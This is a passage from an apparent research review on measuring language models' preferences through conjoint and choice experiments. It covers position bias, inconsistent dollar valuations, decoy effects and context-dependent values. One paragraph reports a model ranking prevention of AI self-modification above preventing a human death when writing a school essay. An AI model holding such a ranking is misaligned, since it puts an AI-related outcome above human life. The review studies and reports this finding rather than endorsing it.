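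Across the seven models with public weights, the order of the options never decided the choice when one investment was better on both return and risk. It decided 14 per cent of choices involving a trade-off and 42 per cent of those in which the investments had nearly equal estimated value. Order therefore matters most when preferences are weak, as Mazeika and colleagues argue. In the trade-offs, it sometimes determined which investment the model bought, so Buchanan and Foster's conclusion that this order bias has no economic consequence holds only for identical investments.

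Won and colleagues give a stronger reason not to treat a 50–50 average as indifference. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 attempts in each order, so it chose each option half the time. Through Anthropic's command-line tool, it favoured the same letter in both orders on 61 per cent of dilemmas. This fell to 39 per cent with direct access and 22 per cent with reasoning enabled. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the share fell from 100 to 22 per cent when they changed the access route and enabled reasoning, and its choices became much more one-sided.

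The models may have formed these preferences while reasoning, so Won and colleagues don't call the later answers the models' true values. But the earlier averages can't establish that the models were indifferent. Reasoning also doesn't reliably reduce position bias. When Buchanan and Foster asked four smaller models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated bias grew in all four and changed direction in one.

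Position bias can create apparent preferences if it affects some options more than others. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses tests of whether models favour text written by other models. Position decided Llama 3.1 70B's choice in 72 per cent of comparisons involving product descriptions it had written, compared with 26 per cent for other descriptions. Averaging over the two orders pulled the win rate of its own descriptions towards 50 per cent, so it seemed to like them less. The difference almost disappeared in comparisons where the order didn't change the answer.

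A similar problem affects rankings of moral principles. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models choose which of two short stories described the worse moral violation. Testing each model at six levels of severity, with the stories in both orders, gave 60 sets of choices. Only 36 sets fitted a single ranking of the seven principles, and reversing the order changed the ranking or made it inconsistent in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's answers, four of the five models had consistent and very similar rankings.

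Wasson and colleagues call these rankings an artefact because they didn't match the rankings from individual sets. That standard is demanding because seven principles can be ordered in 5,040 ways. An average can also capture a real tendency that varies from story to story, as an average marginal component effect (AMCE) does. But the average alone doesn't show whether the model would apply the same ranking to a particular case.

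Won and colleagues recommend reporting how often the same letter wins in both orders alongside any average. If a model picks letters at random 20 times in each order, the same letter will win a majority in both orders 33.9 per cent of the time. With Claude Sonnet 5, the same letter won in both orders on 9 of the 18 dilemmas, which is too few to rule out chance.

### Do different questions imply the same dollar values?

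A model with stable preferences should also give compatible answers to different forms of question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by asking six models what a described user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In one form of question, they asked for the highest price the user would pay for an item. In the other, they showed two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

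For example, suppose Room X costs $200 and Room Y costs $260. The model estimates that the user would pay up to $250 for X and $340 for Y. The user would therefore gain $50 from X and $80 from Y, so Y's price could rise by $30 before the user became indifferent between the rooms. If the model answers $10 when asked directly how much Y's price could rise, its answers disagree by $20, or about 9 per cent of the rooms' average price.

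Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each. They then gave each item the dollar value that best fitted all the answers and measured the typical error that remained. This method requires no assumption about how features such as a view contribute to a room's value, but it does require assuming that each extra dollar of price makes an offer one dollar worse.

The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of typical prices. The last two columns show how often, across 48 pairs of offers, the two forms of question produced answers that differed by more than sampling error, and how often those answers clearly favoured opposite offers.

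| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Answers differed | Opposite offers favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

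The researchers divided each model's answers into nine groups, one for each combination of user and type of item. For five models, no single set of dollar values fitted the answers in any group. For Qwen, the researchers could rule out a consistent set of values in only four groups, but Qwen also had the largest error on hotels. Its answers probably varied too much between attempts for the test to detect smaller inconsistencies.

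The hotel part of the test used only three rooms at three prices and a different set of comparisons, so its errors don't show that models are worse at valuing hotels. Some inconsistency could also be reasonable, because a user on a tight budget may be unable to pay more for a better room however much they would enjoy it. The assumption about price excludes such cases.

The two forms of question usually produced different amounts without clearly favouring different offers. Forced choices might therefore be more stable than stated dollar values, because they depend only on which offer is better. Ford and colleagues didn't ask for forced choices, so their results don't test the willingness to pay that the hotel studies infer from such choices. They also didn't ask people the same questions, and people's stated willingness to pay changes with the wording too.

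## Do attribute number and prominence change the preferences inferred from language models?

The way a test describes an attribute can greatly change what a model seems to prefer. In the hotel test by Reusens and colleagues, shortening the description of one attribute roughly halved what three models appeared willing to pay for it. At least part of the drop probably came from the lost information rather than from the attribute being less prominent. Researchers know much less about the effect of the number of attributes. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives one model the same choices with different numbers of attributes and reports the effects at each number.

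### The value of the hotel club

Before fitting a logit model to each language model's 240 choices, Reusens and colleagues divided every attribute by σ, its standard deviation across all the rooms. This puts attributes as different as price and view on a common scale. To turn a coefficient β back into money, they undo this step and divide by the effect of a dollar:

$$\text{WTP}_k = -\frac{\beta_k/\sigma_k}{\beta_{\text{price}}/\sigma_{\text{price}}}$$

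For Llama 3.3 70B, the coefficients are 1.94 for club access and −1.17 for price. The standard deviation is 0.5 for club access, because half the rooms have it, and about HK$566 for price. Access therefore raises the log-odds of choosing a room by 1.94/0.5, or 3.88, and each extra Hong Kong dollar lowers them by 1.17/566, or 0.00207. Dividing 3.88 by 0.00207 gives a willingness to pay of HK$1,874 for club access.

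They ran the test twice, swapping Room A and Room B the second time. The table gives willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars, alongside the values from the original survey of hotel guests.

| Attribute and order | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access, original order | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Club access, rooms swapped | 1,529 | 1,473 | 725 | 437 |
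| Harbour view, original order | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Harbour view, rooms swapped | 193 | 365 | 241 | 771 |

Llama's HK$1,874 is an extrapolation, because no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600. It means that club access usually outweighed even the largest price difference, but the exact amount depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Such figures can become absurdly large when price hardly affects the choice. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access was HK$92,562 a night.

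The models valued the club much more than the guests did, and Reusens and colleagues suspected that its long description was the reason. The prompt describes the club's extra services, such as breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. Without this description, Llama's willingness to pay fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864, still about twice the guests' HK$437. Averaged over both orders, removing the description about halved the club's value in all three models.

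They also lengthened the description of the harbour view, adding sunsets over the water and beautiful boats owned by famous people. The value of the view almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for GPT-4o and Llama.

Neither test isolates prominence, because the extra words also contain information. A person would pay more for a club after learning that it serves breakfast. Without the explanation, the model has to infer what the club offers and may infer something less valuable. The club test is still fairer, because its explanation appears in every room's description, whether or not the room includes access. The harbour-view test mentions boats and sunsets only when describing rooms with the view, which makes those descriptions longer and more flattering.

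The estimates also change when the information stays the same. Swapping the order of the rooms cut Llama's estimated value for the view by more than half and tripled GPT-4o's. The same formula put Llama's preference for the first-listed room at between about HK$660 and HK$960, more than its value for the view. Three paraphrases of the prompt changed Gemini's values little, GPT-4o's more, and Llama's most, with some of Llama's becoming negative. Changing the currency or the temperature generally had less effect.

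Llama's result for the shorter club description could therefore be partly due to chance. The fall is more convincing because it appeared in all three models, including Gemini, whose values hardly changed with paraphrasing.

### Separating length from meaning

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested whether extra text matters by itself. They took pairs of products with the same price, rating and specifications and added a sentence with almost no useful information to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point is the sentence's *price-equivalent*. They balanced which product had the sentence and which came first.

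The table shows GPT-4o's price-equivalents as percentages of the product's price.

| Sentence on one product | Sentence on the other | Headphones | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| best-seller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | none | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| best-seller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | neutral, same length | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| neutral | none | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| neutral | another neutral | 0.9 | 0.6 |

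The best-seller claim keeps most of its value when the other product has a neutral sentence of the same length, so the claim's meaning matters much more than its length. A test of expert approval also supports this: "Recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9 per cent on a coffee machine, while a version that named relevant experts was worth 21.6 per cent.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the neutral sentence was worth nothing and the best-seller claim was worth 13.4 per cent. If extra words alone add so little value, the loss of information probably explains most of the HK$1,010 fall in the value inferred for the club from Llama's choices. However, the neutral sentence was tested on headphones rather than hotel rooms, and it did not explain an attribute.

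At equal prices, GPT-4o still chose the headphones with the neutral sentence almost every time. It chose those with the best-seller claim every time, so a forced choice with no price difference would make the two look equally powerful. Like the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the choice share shows how often something decides the comparison rather than how much it is worth.

Wording can change a model's choices even when the information is the same. When one product was described as kept by nine out of ten buyers and the other as returned by one in ten, GPT-4o accepted a premium of 22.3 per cent for the first wording. The premium was 7.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet, 1.6 per cent for GPT-4o mini and zero for Llama 3.3 70B. Giving the same number as a percentage or a fraction made no difference to GPT-4o. Test designers therefore can't assume that equivalent descriptions are interchangeable,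 or that a wording that works for one model will work for another.

These figures are rough because each condition used only six pairs of products. For the best-seller claim, price-equivalents ranged from 10 per cent to more than 26 per cent across the pairs. Rephrasing the request also changed the values of strong claims by up to about eight percentage points.

### Treats and routine purchases

Words elsewhere in the prompt can also change a model's choices, even when the descriptions of the options stay the same. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested this by asking twelve models to choose between standard and premium versions of 100 everyday products. Before each question, they described the purchase as either pleasurable, such as a treat after earning a small reward, or practical, such as an ordinary purchase made for no special reason. The wording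 came from consumer research, which predicts that people in a pleasurable setting care more about quality and less about price.

All twelve models chose the premium product more often with the pleasurable wording than with the practical wording, on average more than twice as often. The direction matches human behaviour, but Sun and colleagues can't compare the size directly because they didn't put the same questions to people. They do note that paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account had the smallest effect on the models, a 36 per cent increase in premium choices, although similar changes have substantial effects on people.

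They then tested whether the wording changed the weights. In one set of questions they raised the premium product's price, at most doubling it, and in another they varied its quality slightly. For ten of the models, they could measure the log-odds of each choice and estimate how strongly price and quality affected them under each wording. There were five pairs of wordings, which made 50 combinations of model and wording pair.

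| Effect of the pleasurable wording | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| less sensitive to price, more sensitive to quality | 26% |
| more sensitive to price, less sensitive to quality | 12% |
| both sensitivities rise, or both fall | 62% |

Only the first row has the pattern predicted for people. If each sensitivity were equally likely to rise or fall, about 25 per cent of the combinations would be in that row by chance. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' choices shift like people's, but that the models don't reliably reweight price and quality as people do.

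This test may be too strict, because their theory concerns the ratio between the two weights. Suppose the practical wording gives coefficients of 2 for quality and −1 for price, and the pleasurable wording gives 1.5 and −0.5. Both sensitivities have fallen, so this case belongs in the last row, but the ratio of quality to price has risen in size from 2 to 3, as the theory predicts. Estimating the ratio for each combination would show how many of the 62 per cent are like this.

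If the ratio doesn't change, the wording may simply give the premium product the same advantage however much better or more expensive it is. A researcher who fitted only price and quality would mistake this advantage for a change in the weights of those attributes, because the premium product is always better and more expensive.

The wording also contains information about the buyer, so an assistant that recommends a better product to someone who wants a treat may be making a sensible inference. This could explain why larger models aren't reliably less sensitive to the wording. The largest Gemma 3 model reacted about three times as strongly as the smallest, while the two largest Qwen 3 models reacted less than the two smaller ones. Reasoning before answering didn't reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen models and increased it in two.

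In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) assume that salience distorts people's comparisons, while an AI agent shopping for a buyer always selects the product with the highest true value for that buyer. They derive the consequences for prices and profits but don't measure any model's choices, so their economic theory isn't evidence that real models are unaffected by salience.

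### Decoys

In the *attraction effect*, adding a decoy makes another option look better without changing that option's description. Suppose a guest is choosing between a cheap room with a city view and an expensive one with a harbour view. The hotel then adds a third room that also has the harbour view but costs more than the second room and is on a worse floor. Nobody should want the third room, but adding it tends to make people choose the second one more often.

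Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found the same effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acted as recruiters. The effect persisted when they warned the models about decoys, and it grew stronger when the decoy's description included irrelevant details such as gender. In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) tested several GPT models for attraction and three related effects found in people. All four effects appeared in the same direction as in people, although the detailed patterns differed.

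The size of the decoy effect is harder to compare between models and people. Laboratory researchers usually offer people two serious options and one decoy, while shops offer many products at once. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from British grocery stores and found that decoys changed preferences by only about 1 per cent. A large effect in a model's three-option test would therefore not show that the model is more susceptible to decoys than a shopper is.

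A more recent paper, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The test used classification tasks, such as deciding which category a message to a bank belongs to. Adding an option similar to the wrong answer took probability away from that answer, the opposite of what the attraction effect predicts. The log-odds shifted towards the correct answer by 0.099, which would raise its share from 50 to about 52.5 per cent in an evenly balanced case.

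People show this *similarity effect* too, since two similar options can divide the same supporters. The experiment shows that extra options can change how a current system compares the original two. Adding a clone of an existing option changed Jev's top choice in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 6 per cent for the other additions. But classification has a correct answer, so the experiment doesn't directly test preferences.

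Buchanan and Foster found a related problem with investments. They added a third asset with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the original assets. This asset gives no reason to favour either original, but adding it changed how strongly the models preferred one to the other. The order of preference was fairly stable, and the change affects the choice only when a model is close to indifferent.

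A conjoint test with two profiles has no third option that could act as a decoy. Decoys are a greater risk in tests with more options, such as the hotel audit, in which twelve models each choose from five hotels.

### Large and small differences between levels

Better ratings make both people and shopping models more likely to choose a product, but the measured effect on models is much larger. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which tested 17 models, better ratings made even GPT-4o mini, one of the less responsive models, about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a product. This was more than four times the human effect. Ratings had little influence on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, because they chose largely based on the order of the products.

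Less noise in the model's choices could produce such a gap by itself. Suppose a better rating raises a person's log-odds of choosing a product from 0 to 0.2, which increases the probability from 50 to 55 per cent. For a model with the same trade-offs but about a quarter of the noise, the better rating would raise the log-odds to 0.85 and the probability to 70 per cent. The effect on the probability would be four times as large, but the same price increase would offset it in both cases.

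Very small differences can have no effect on a model's choice. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found that GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest product about 9 per cent of the time when it was only slightly cheaper. When one product was rated 0.1 higher, the rate of failing to choose it ranged from zero for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71.7 per cent for GPT-4o. The models may give less weight to small differences, as salience theory would suggest, or a fixed bias towards a position may outweigh the small advantage.

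None of these experiments shows whether a wider range of levels changes an attribute's weight. This is difficult to test when each task has two options and runs in a separate call, because the only range the model sees is the difference between the two levels. If a dollar counts for less when the prices are far apart, the cause could be the wider range or a price effect that flattens. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a third room that widens the price range while keeping the original two the same, but they would then have to rule out other effects of adding an option.

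### The missing experiment on attribute number

The closest evidence on attribute number comes from another experiment by Buecheler and colleagues. They presented GPT-4o with products carrying every combination of popularity, scarcity and expert-approval claims, and replaced each absent claim with a neutral sentence. On the log-odds scale, they couldn't detect any change in one claim's effect when the others were present, as would be expected if the model gave each claim a fixed weight.

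The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of longer descriptions, however, because the neutral sentences kept the length constant. It also used only six pairs of products, too few to rule out moderate changes, and its three claims were far fewer than the 22 attributes that some human respondents saw.

Comparing existing studies with different numbers of attributes can't fill the gap. Adding attributes lowers AMCEs even if the weights stay fixed, and it can also remove masking. According to *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), researchers using the usual design in human studies generally can't use data from a test that includes an extra attribute to recover the effect they would have found without it. Leaving the attribute out of the analysis doesn't help, because the respondents still saw it.

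The studies also differ in much more than length. The six that Hung and colleagues reran on language models covered topics from housing to climate agreements, and none had both a short and a long version. Many of their estimates varied between models by more than sampling error would explain. Someone comparing a short study of one model with a long study of another could easily mistake this difference between models for an effect of attribute number.

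Even studies with the same number of attributes may not be comparable. Reusens and colleagues offered a choice of two hotel rooms, and Baig and colleagues a choice of five hotels, with each option described by seven attributes. A chooser with no preferences would pick each option 50 per cent of the time in the first test and 20 per cent in the second, so the AMCEs start from different baselines.

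A direct experiment would be easier with a model than with people, because a model can judge the same pair of rooms at every description length in separate calls, with no memory of the other versions.

### What to expect from a model that reads every word

The eye-tracking experiments showed that people often skip attributes. A language model processes the whole prompt, but some words may influence its answer more than others. The three patterns described earlier would then have somewhat different causes in models than in people.

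Suppose a model divides a fixed total influence *S* among the attributes, much as Fu and Li assume that people do, and each attribute's share depends on the pull *r* of its text:

$$\beta_k = S\,\frac{r_k}{\sum_j r_j}$$

This is only an illustration. Language models have a mechanism called attention that assigns weights to words, but Sun and colleagues caution against interpreting it as human attention. Later stages of the calculation can amplify or cancel these weights.

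Suppose *S* is 6, and the pulls are 1 for a harbour view, 2 for the club and 3 for a price difference of HK$800. The researcher can then add two attributes with a combined pull of 6, or double the club's pull by lengthening its description.

| Version of the test | View coefficient | Club coefficient | Price coefficient | Value of view (HK$) | Value of club (HK$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 267 | 533 |
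| Two more attributes, fixed weights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 267 | 533 |
| Two more attributes, shared influence | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 267 | 533 |
| Longer club description | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 | 267 | 1,067 |
| Two more attributes, and price loses half its pull | 0.57 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 533 | 1,067 |

If adding attributes leaves the weights fixed, the AMCEs fall but the coefficients don't. If the attributes share a fixed total influence, all the coefficients shrink by the same factor. The model gives some words much more weight than others, but it already did so in the short test, so this doesn't distort the trade-offs between the original attributes unless the added text changes their relative weights.

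That could happen if the new attributes move price from the end of the list to the middle, where it might have less influence. The last row shows that every willingness to pay would then rise, even though nothing about the view or the club had changed. A researcher who finds that all the values have doubled should therefore check the price coefficient first.

Trade-offs can also change for a good reason. If the club includes breakfast and the researcher adds free breakfast as a separate attribute, the club should add less value to rooms that already come with breakfast, because otherwise breakfast would be counted twice.

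Readers can also use the table to check whether the longer description affected only the club. If it did, the club's value should change while the view's value stays the same. If the values of all the other attributes change together, the price coefficient has probably changed too. This check can't separate the effect of information from the effect of prominence on the club's value. That would require a neutral explanation of the same length.

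When all the attribute weights shrink by the same factor, the same room stays ahead, so the change is easy to miss at temperature zero. But it can still change the answers of a model with position bias. Suppose Room B is ahead by 1.5 in log-odds and being listed first adds 1. The model picks Room B in both orders. If the attribute weights halve, Room B's advantage falls to 0.75, and the model picks whichever room is listed first. The position effect would appear to have grown, although only the attribute weights have changed.

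If researchers have access to the model's log-odds, they can detect this by averaging them over both orders, as Buchanan and Foster do. The average falls from 1.5 to 0.75, while the position effect stays at 1.

Log-odds also remove one ambiguity that affects human data, because the researcher sets the temperature and so knows how much randomness enters the answer. But Buchanan and Foster have to assume that the scale linking a model's preferences to its log-odds is the same in every prompt. If a longer prompt makes a model less decisive about everything, its log-odds look the same as if the attributes were dividing a fixed total influence among themselves.

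## Which behaviour should the inferred preferences match?

Whether an estimate of preferences is distorted depends on what it was meant to match. For people, that is usually their behaviour outside the survey, such as what they buy or how they vote. The equivalent for a language model is the choices it makes when it is used for real work, but one model may do many kinds of work, and its trade-offs can differ between them.

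### Swiss votes on citizenship

Researchers can rarely check a conjoint experiment against real choices, because they seldom know what information people had when they chose. An exception is Switzerland, where some municipalities held secret ballots on immigrants' citizenship applications until 2003. Each voter received a leaflet giving the applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and similar details. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with a 2014 survey of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. Respondents judged invented applicants described by seven attributes that closely matched those on the leaflets.

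The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of five designs. In four of them, respondents read either vignettes (short paragraphs much like the leaflets) or conjoint tables, saw applicants either singly or in pairs, and accepted or rejected each one. In the fifth, they had to choose one applicant from each pair. A separate sample of university students and staff also made forced choices.

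The table compares 21 attribute effects in each survey with the same effects in the real votes. For the last column, the researchers used the survey effects to predict how often voters would reject each real applicant, then correlated these predictions with those of a regression fitted to the real votes.

| Survey design | Average difference (points) | Largest difference (points) | Correlation of predictions |
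|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.49 |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.49 |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.44 |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 |

The average differences make the surveys look more accurate than they were. Most of the 21 effects were close to zero in the real votes, so a survey that found no effects would also have a fairly small average difference. The correlation is a better test of whether the survey identified the attributes that mattered, but it doesn't depend on the overall size of the effects, so it would be 1 even if every survey estimate were half the real effect.

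Origin mattered most in the real votes. Voters were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey or Yugoslavia than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The paired conjoint reproduced this penalty almost exactly. The forced-choice version also showed it but overestimated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points.

No design predicted the overall rejection rate well. Voters rejected 37 per cent of applicants, while the paired conjoint predicted 21 per cent. A forced choice can't measure this rate, because respondents must reject exactly half of the applicants.

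Fu and Li attribute the close match to the survey and the ballot having almost the same consideration set. All five designs showed the same attributes, yet the single vignette, which looked most like the leaflet, produced no clear penalty for any origin. The shared set may therefore have been necessary, but it wasn't enough. In the single-vignette design, 72 per cent of respondents accepted every applicant, compared with 56 per cent in the paired conjoint. Hainmueller and colleagues think comparing two applicants encouraged people to read more carefully. Survey effects can therefore be smaller than real ones as well as larger.

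### Realistic and unrealistic profiles

Even if a survey reproduces every individual choice correctly, its AMCE can differ from the real one because it averages over different profiles. Suppose a hotel guest likes a harbour view from a high floor, but finds harbour rooms on low floors noisy. The guest ranks the four kinds of room in this order:

1. high floor, harbour view
2. high floor, city view
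3. low floor, city view
4. low floor, harbour view

Half of the rooms have a harbour view, and a share *q* of rooms with each view are on a high floor. The guest always picks the higher-ranked room and tosses a coin between identical ones. On a high floor, replacing a city view with a harbour view moves a room from second place to first. This raises its chance of winning by one half against any other high-floor room and makes no difference against a low-floor room, so the effect is *q*/2. On a low floor, the same change moves the room from third place to fourth, and the effect is −(1 − *q*)/2. The AMCE is the average of the two:

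$$\text{AMCE} = q\cdot\frac{q}{2} - (1-q)\cdot\frac{1-q}{2} = q - \frac{1}{2}$$

| Rooms on a high floor | Effect of harbour view, high floor | Effect of harbour view, low floor | AMCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +5 | −45 | −40 |
| 50% | +25 | −25 | 0 |
| 90% | +45 | −5 | +40 |

In a standard test, high and low floors are equally likely, and the view has no average effect. In a tower where 90 per cent of the rooms are on high floors, a harbour view would make the same guest 40 percentage points more likely to choose a room, and in a low building with the opposite mix, 40 points less likely.

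*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reviewed political science articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88 per cent of conjoint studies gave all levels equal probability. It distinguishes the resulting uniform AMCE from the *population AMCE*, which averages over the profiles in a chosen target population. The two differ if an attribute's effect on the choice depends on other attributes, including those of the rival profile, and the target population has a different mix of those attributes from the experiment.

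Researchers reanalysed an experiment in which 1,583 people chose between political candidates with 13 attributes. In the original data, two thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with only three of the 296 real Republican legislators whom the researchers classified.

With uniform profiles, being a woman had almost no effect on a congressional candidate's chances (−0.09 points). With profiles resembling members of the 115th Congress, it lowered Republicans' chances by 2.0 points and raised Democrats' by 5.7. Party explained less than a fifth of the change for Democrats. Much of the rest came from other attributes whose distributions also differed from uniform, such as positions on military spending. For presidential candidates, realistic profiles made little difference because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other attributes.

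The congressional estimates are less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. De la Cuesta and colleagues obtained them by fitting a model to the original data, treating that model as true, and simulating an experiment with realistic profiles. When they instead reweighted the model's estimates directly, the results were similar but much less precise. The intervals from this second method included zero for both parties when congressional and presidential candidates were combined.

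### Carrying an effect into another setting

In the April 2026 revision of their theory, Fu and Li call the general problem "decision-environment transportability", meaning whether an effect found in one decision environment carries over to another. They separate this from the familiar worry that survey respondents may differ from the wider population. They say attention and salience can change the effect even if the people, the information being tested and the outcome all stay the same.

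An earlier version gives a possible example from research on corruption. Voters punished corrupt politicians in a survey experiment, but did nothing when they received the same kind of information about their own mayor.

How much of a test's result must carry over to behaviour outside the test depends on the test's purpose. Fu and Li distinguish the size of an effect, its direction, and the relative importance of attributes. A policymaker estimating the benefits of a programme needs the size, while a researcher testing a theory may need only the direction. The Swiss forced-choice survey was good enough to identify origin as a major influence, but not to estimate the size of the effect of being born in Switzerland.

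The theory is hard to apply to people, because researchers seldom know what a voter or shopper considers outside the survey. A company that runs an AI booking assistant can record every word the model receives, but the record doesn't show how much each word affects the model's choice.

### Are a model's preferences stable?

Some researchers think a model has a stable set of utilities, which a good test can recover. Mazeika and colleagues support this view with evidence that one set of utilities predicts a model's choices well and changes little when the questions are translated or reworded. If this view is right, two careful tests that disagree can't both measure the model's preferences correctly.

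Others think the context partly creates the preferences. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that models learn from news sites, internet forums and many other sources whose writers have different values. They suggest that different tasks may activate different values. If so, there is no single set of values for a test to recover.

Accurate predictions of a model's choices in one setting don't settle the question, because both theories allow for them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models on four topics, and these correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, but all the choices came from the same kind of question. A model could value a harbour view at HK$400 when planning a holiday and HK$100 when planning a business trip, and be perfectly predictable in each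 case.

A stronger test is whether utilities fitted in one setting predict behaviour in another. The same paper reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour, since preferred outcomes did not work as incentives. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inferred preferences from models' answers to separate questions and used them to predict choices in the final round of several games. They chose the final round because the models no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models would win for themselves. Errors about the partner's winnings and the environment varied with the game and the model.

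### The same choices in five contexts

Trhlik and colleagues tested the effect of context by giving five models the same pairs of options, both with no task attached and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason briefly before choosing A or B.

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10 per cent. Changing the temperature did so in 5 per cent, which is about what chance would produce.

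In another, the models chose between 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths prevented and a nuclear war. Each model made 24,500 choices in each context. The overall rankings stayed very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. This is partly because the outcomes were so different. A model is unlikely to prefer a nuclear war to a small debt in any context. When the researchers compared only the outcomes involving human lives, the average correlation fell to 0.88, and the correlation between Qwen3's two least similar contexts was 0.42.

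Some of the preferences that changed between contexts are relevant to safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog script, and for none in the other three contexts.

The researchers also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Differences in choice noise between contexts can't easily explain this variation, because they would largely cancel out of the ratios.

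However, these rates depend heavily on the outcome "no change", which the researchers set to zero in every context. Suppose two outcomes have utilities of 2 and 1, so the rate is 2. If a different context makes "no change" more attractive by 0.5, their utilities fall to 1.5 and 0.5 and the rate rises to 3, even though the model's preference between the two outcomes is the same. The figure of 2.47 is therefore good evidence that something in the utilities changed, but it doesn't mean a model would give up 2.47 times as many lives of one kind for another.

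Trhlik and colleagues also leave open whether context changes what a model prefers or only its estimate of what the user expects. A human ghostwriter might recommend different countries in a news article and a video blog without changing their mind about either country. This distinction matters much more to a researcher who wants to know what goals a model would pursue by itself than to someone who only wants to predict what the model will write.

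Removing the context doesn't reveal the model's underlying preferences either. With no task attached, all five models favoured richer countries more than they did on average across the contexts. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem in shopping decisions. The models they tested already leaned towards premium products when the purchase wasn't described, so most of the difference between practical and pleasurable purchases came from describing the purchase as practical.

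### Consistent choices within one task

Choices between full profiles suggest that a model's weights can be fairly consistent within a single task. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and durability, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on everything. The researchers tested each model with and without extended reasoning, and fitted a separate logit model for each setting and type of product.

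The fitted weights correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. Weighting all four attributes equally was 11 per cent less accurate, so much of this success didn't require knowing a model's particular priorities. But 80.4 per cent is close to the highest score possible. Two answers to the same problem, sometimes with the attributes or options reordered, agreed only 73 per cent of the time. At that level of agreement, even someone who knew each model's usual choice on every problem could predict at most about 84 per cent of its answers.

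The models were less reliable when they named the attribute that mattered most, choosing the one with the largest estimated influence 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches were near ties, but others were real errors. In 314 mismatches, the researchers removed each of the two attributes in turn from the descriptions. Removing the attribute with the largest estimated influence changed the choice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the attribute the model had named. Asking a model to explain its choice is therefore a poor way to check its estimated weights.

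Freedman and Toni describe the models' priorities as "probabilistic and local". They didn't test whether the weights from one task predict choices in another, so their results are compatible with either theory. Together with the evidence on context, these results suggest that a model can have fairly consistent weights within a task, and that its preferences between very different outcomes often carry over to other tasks. Its closer trade-offs are much less likely to carry over.

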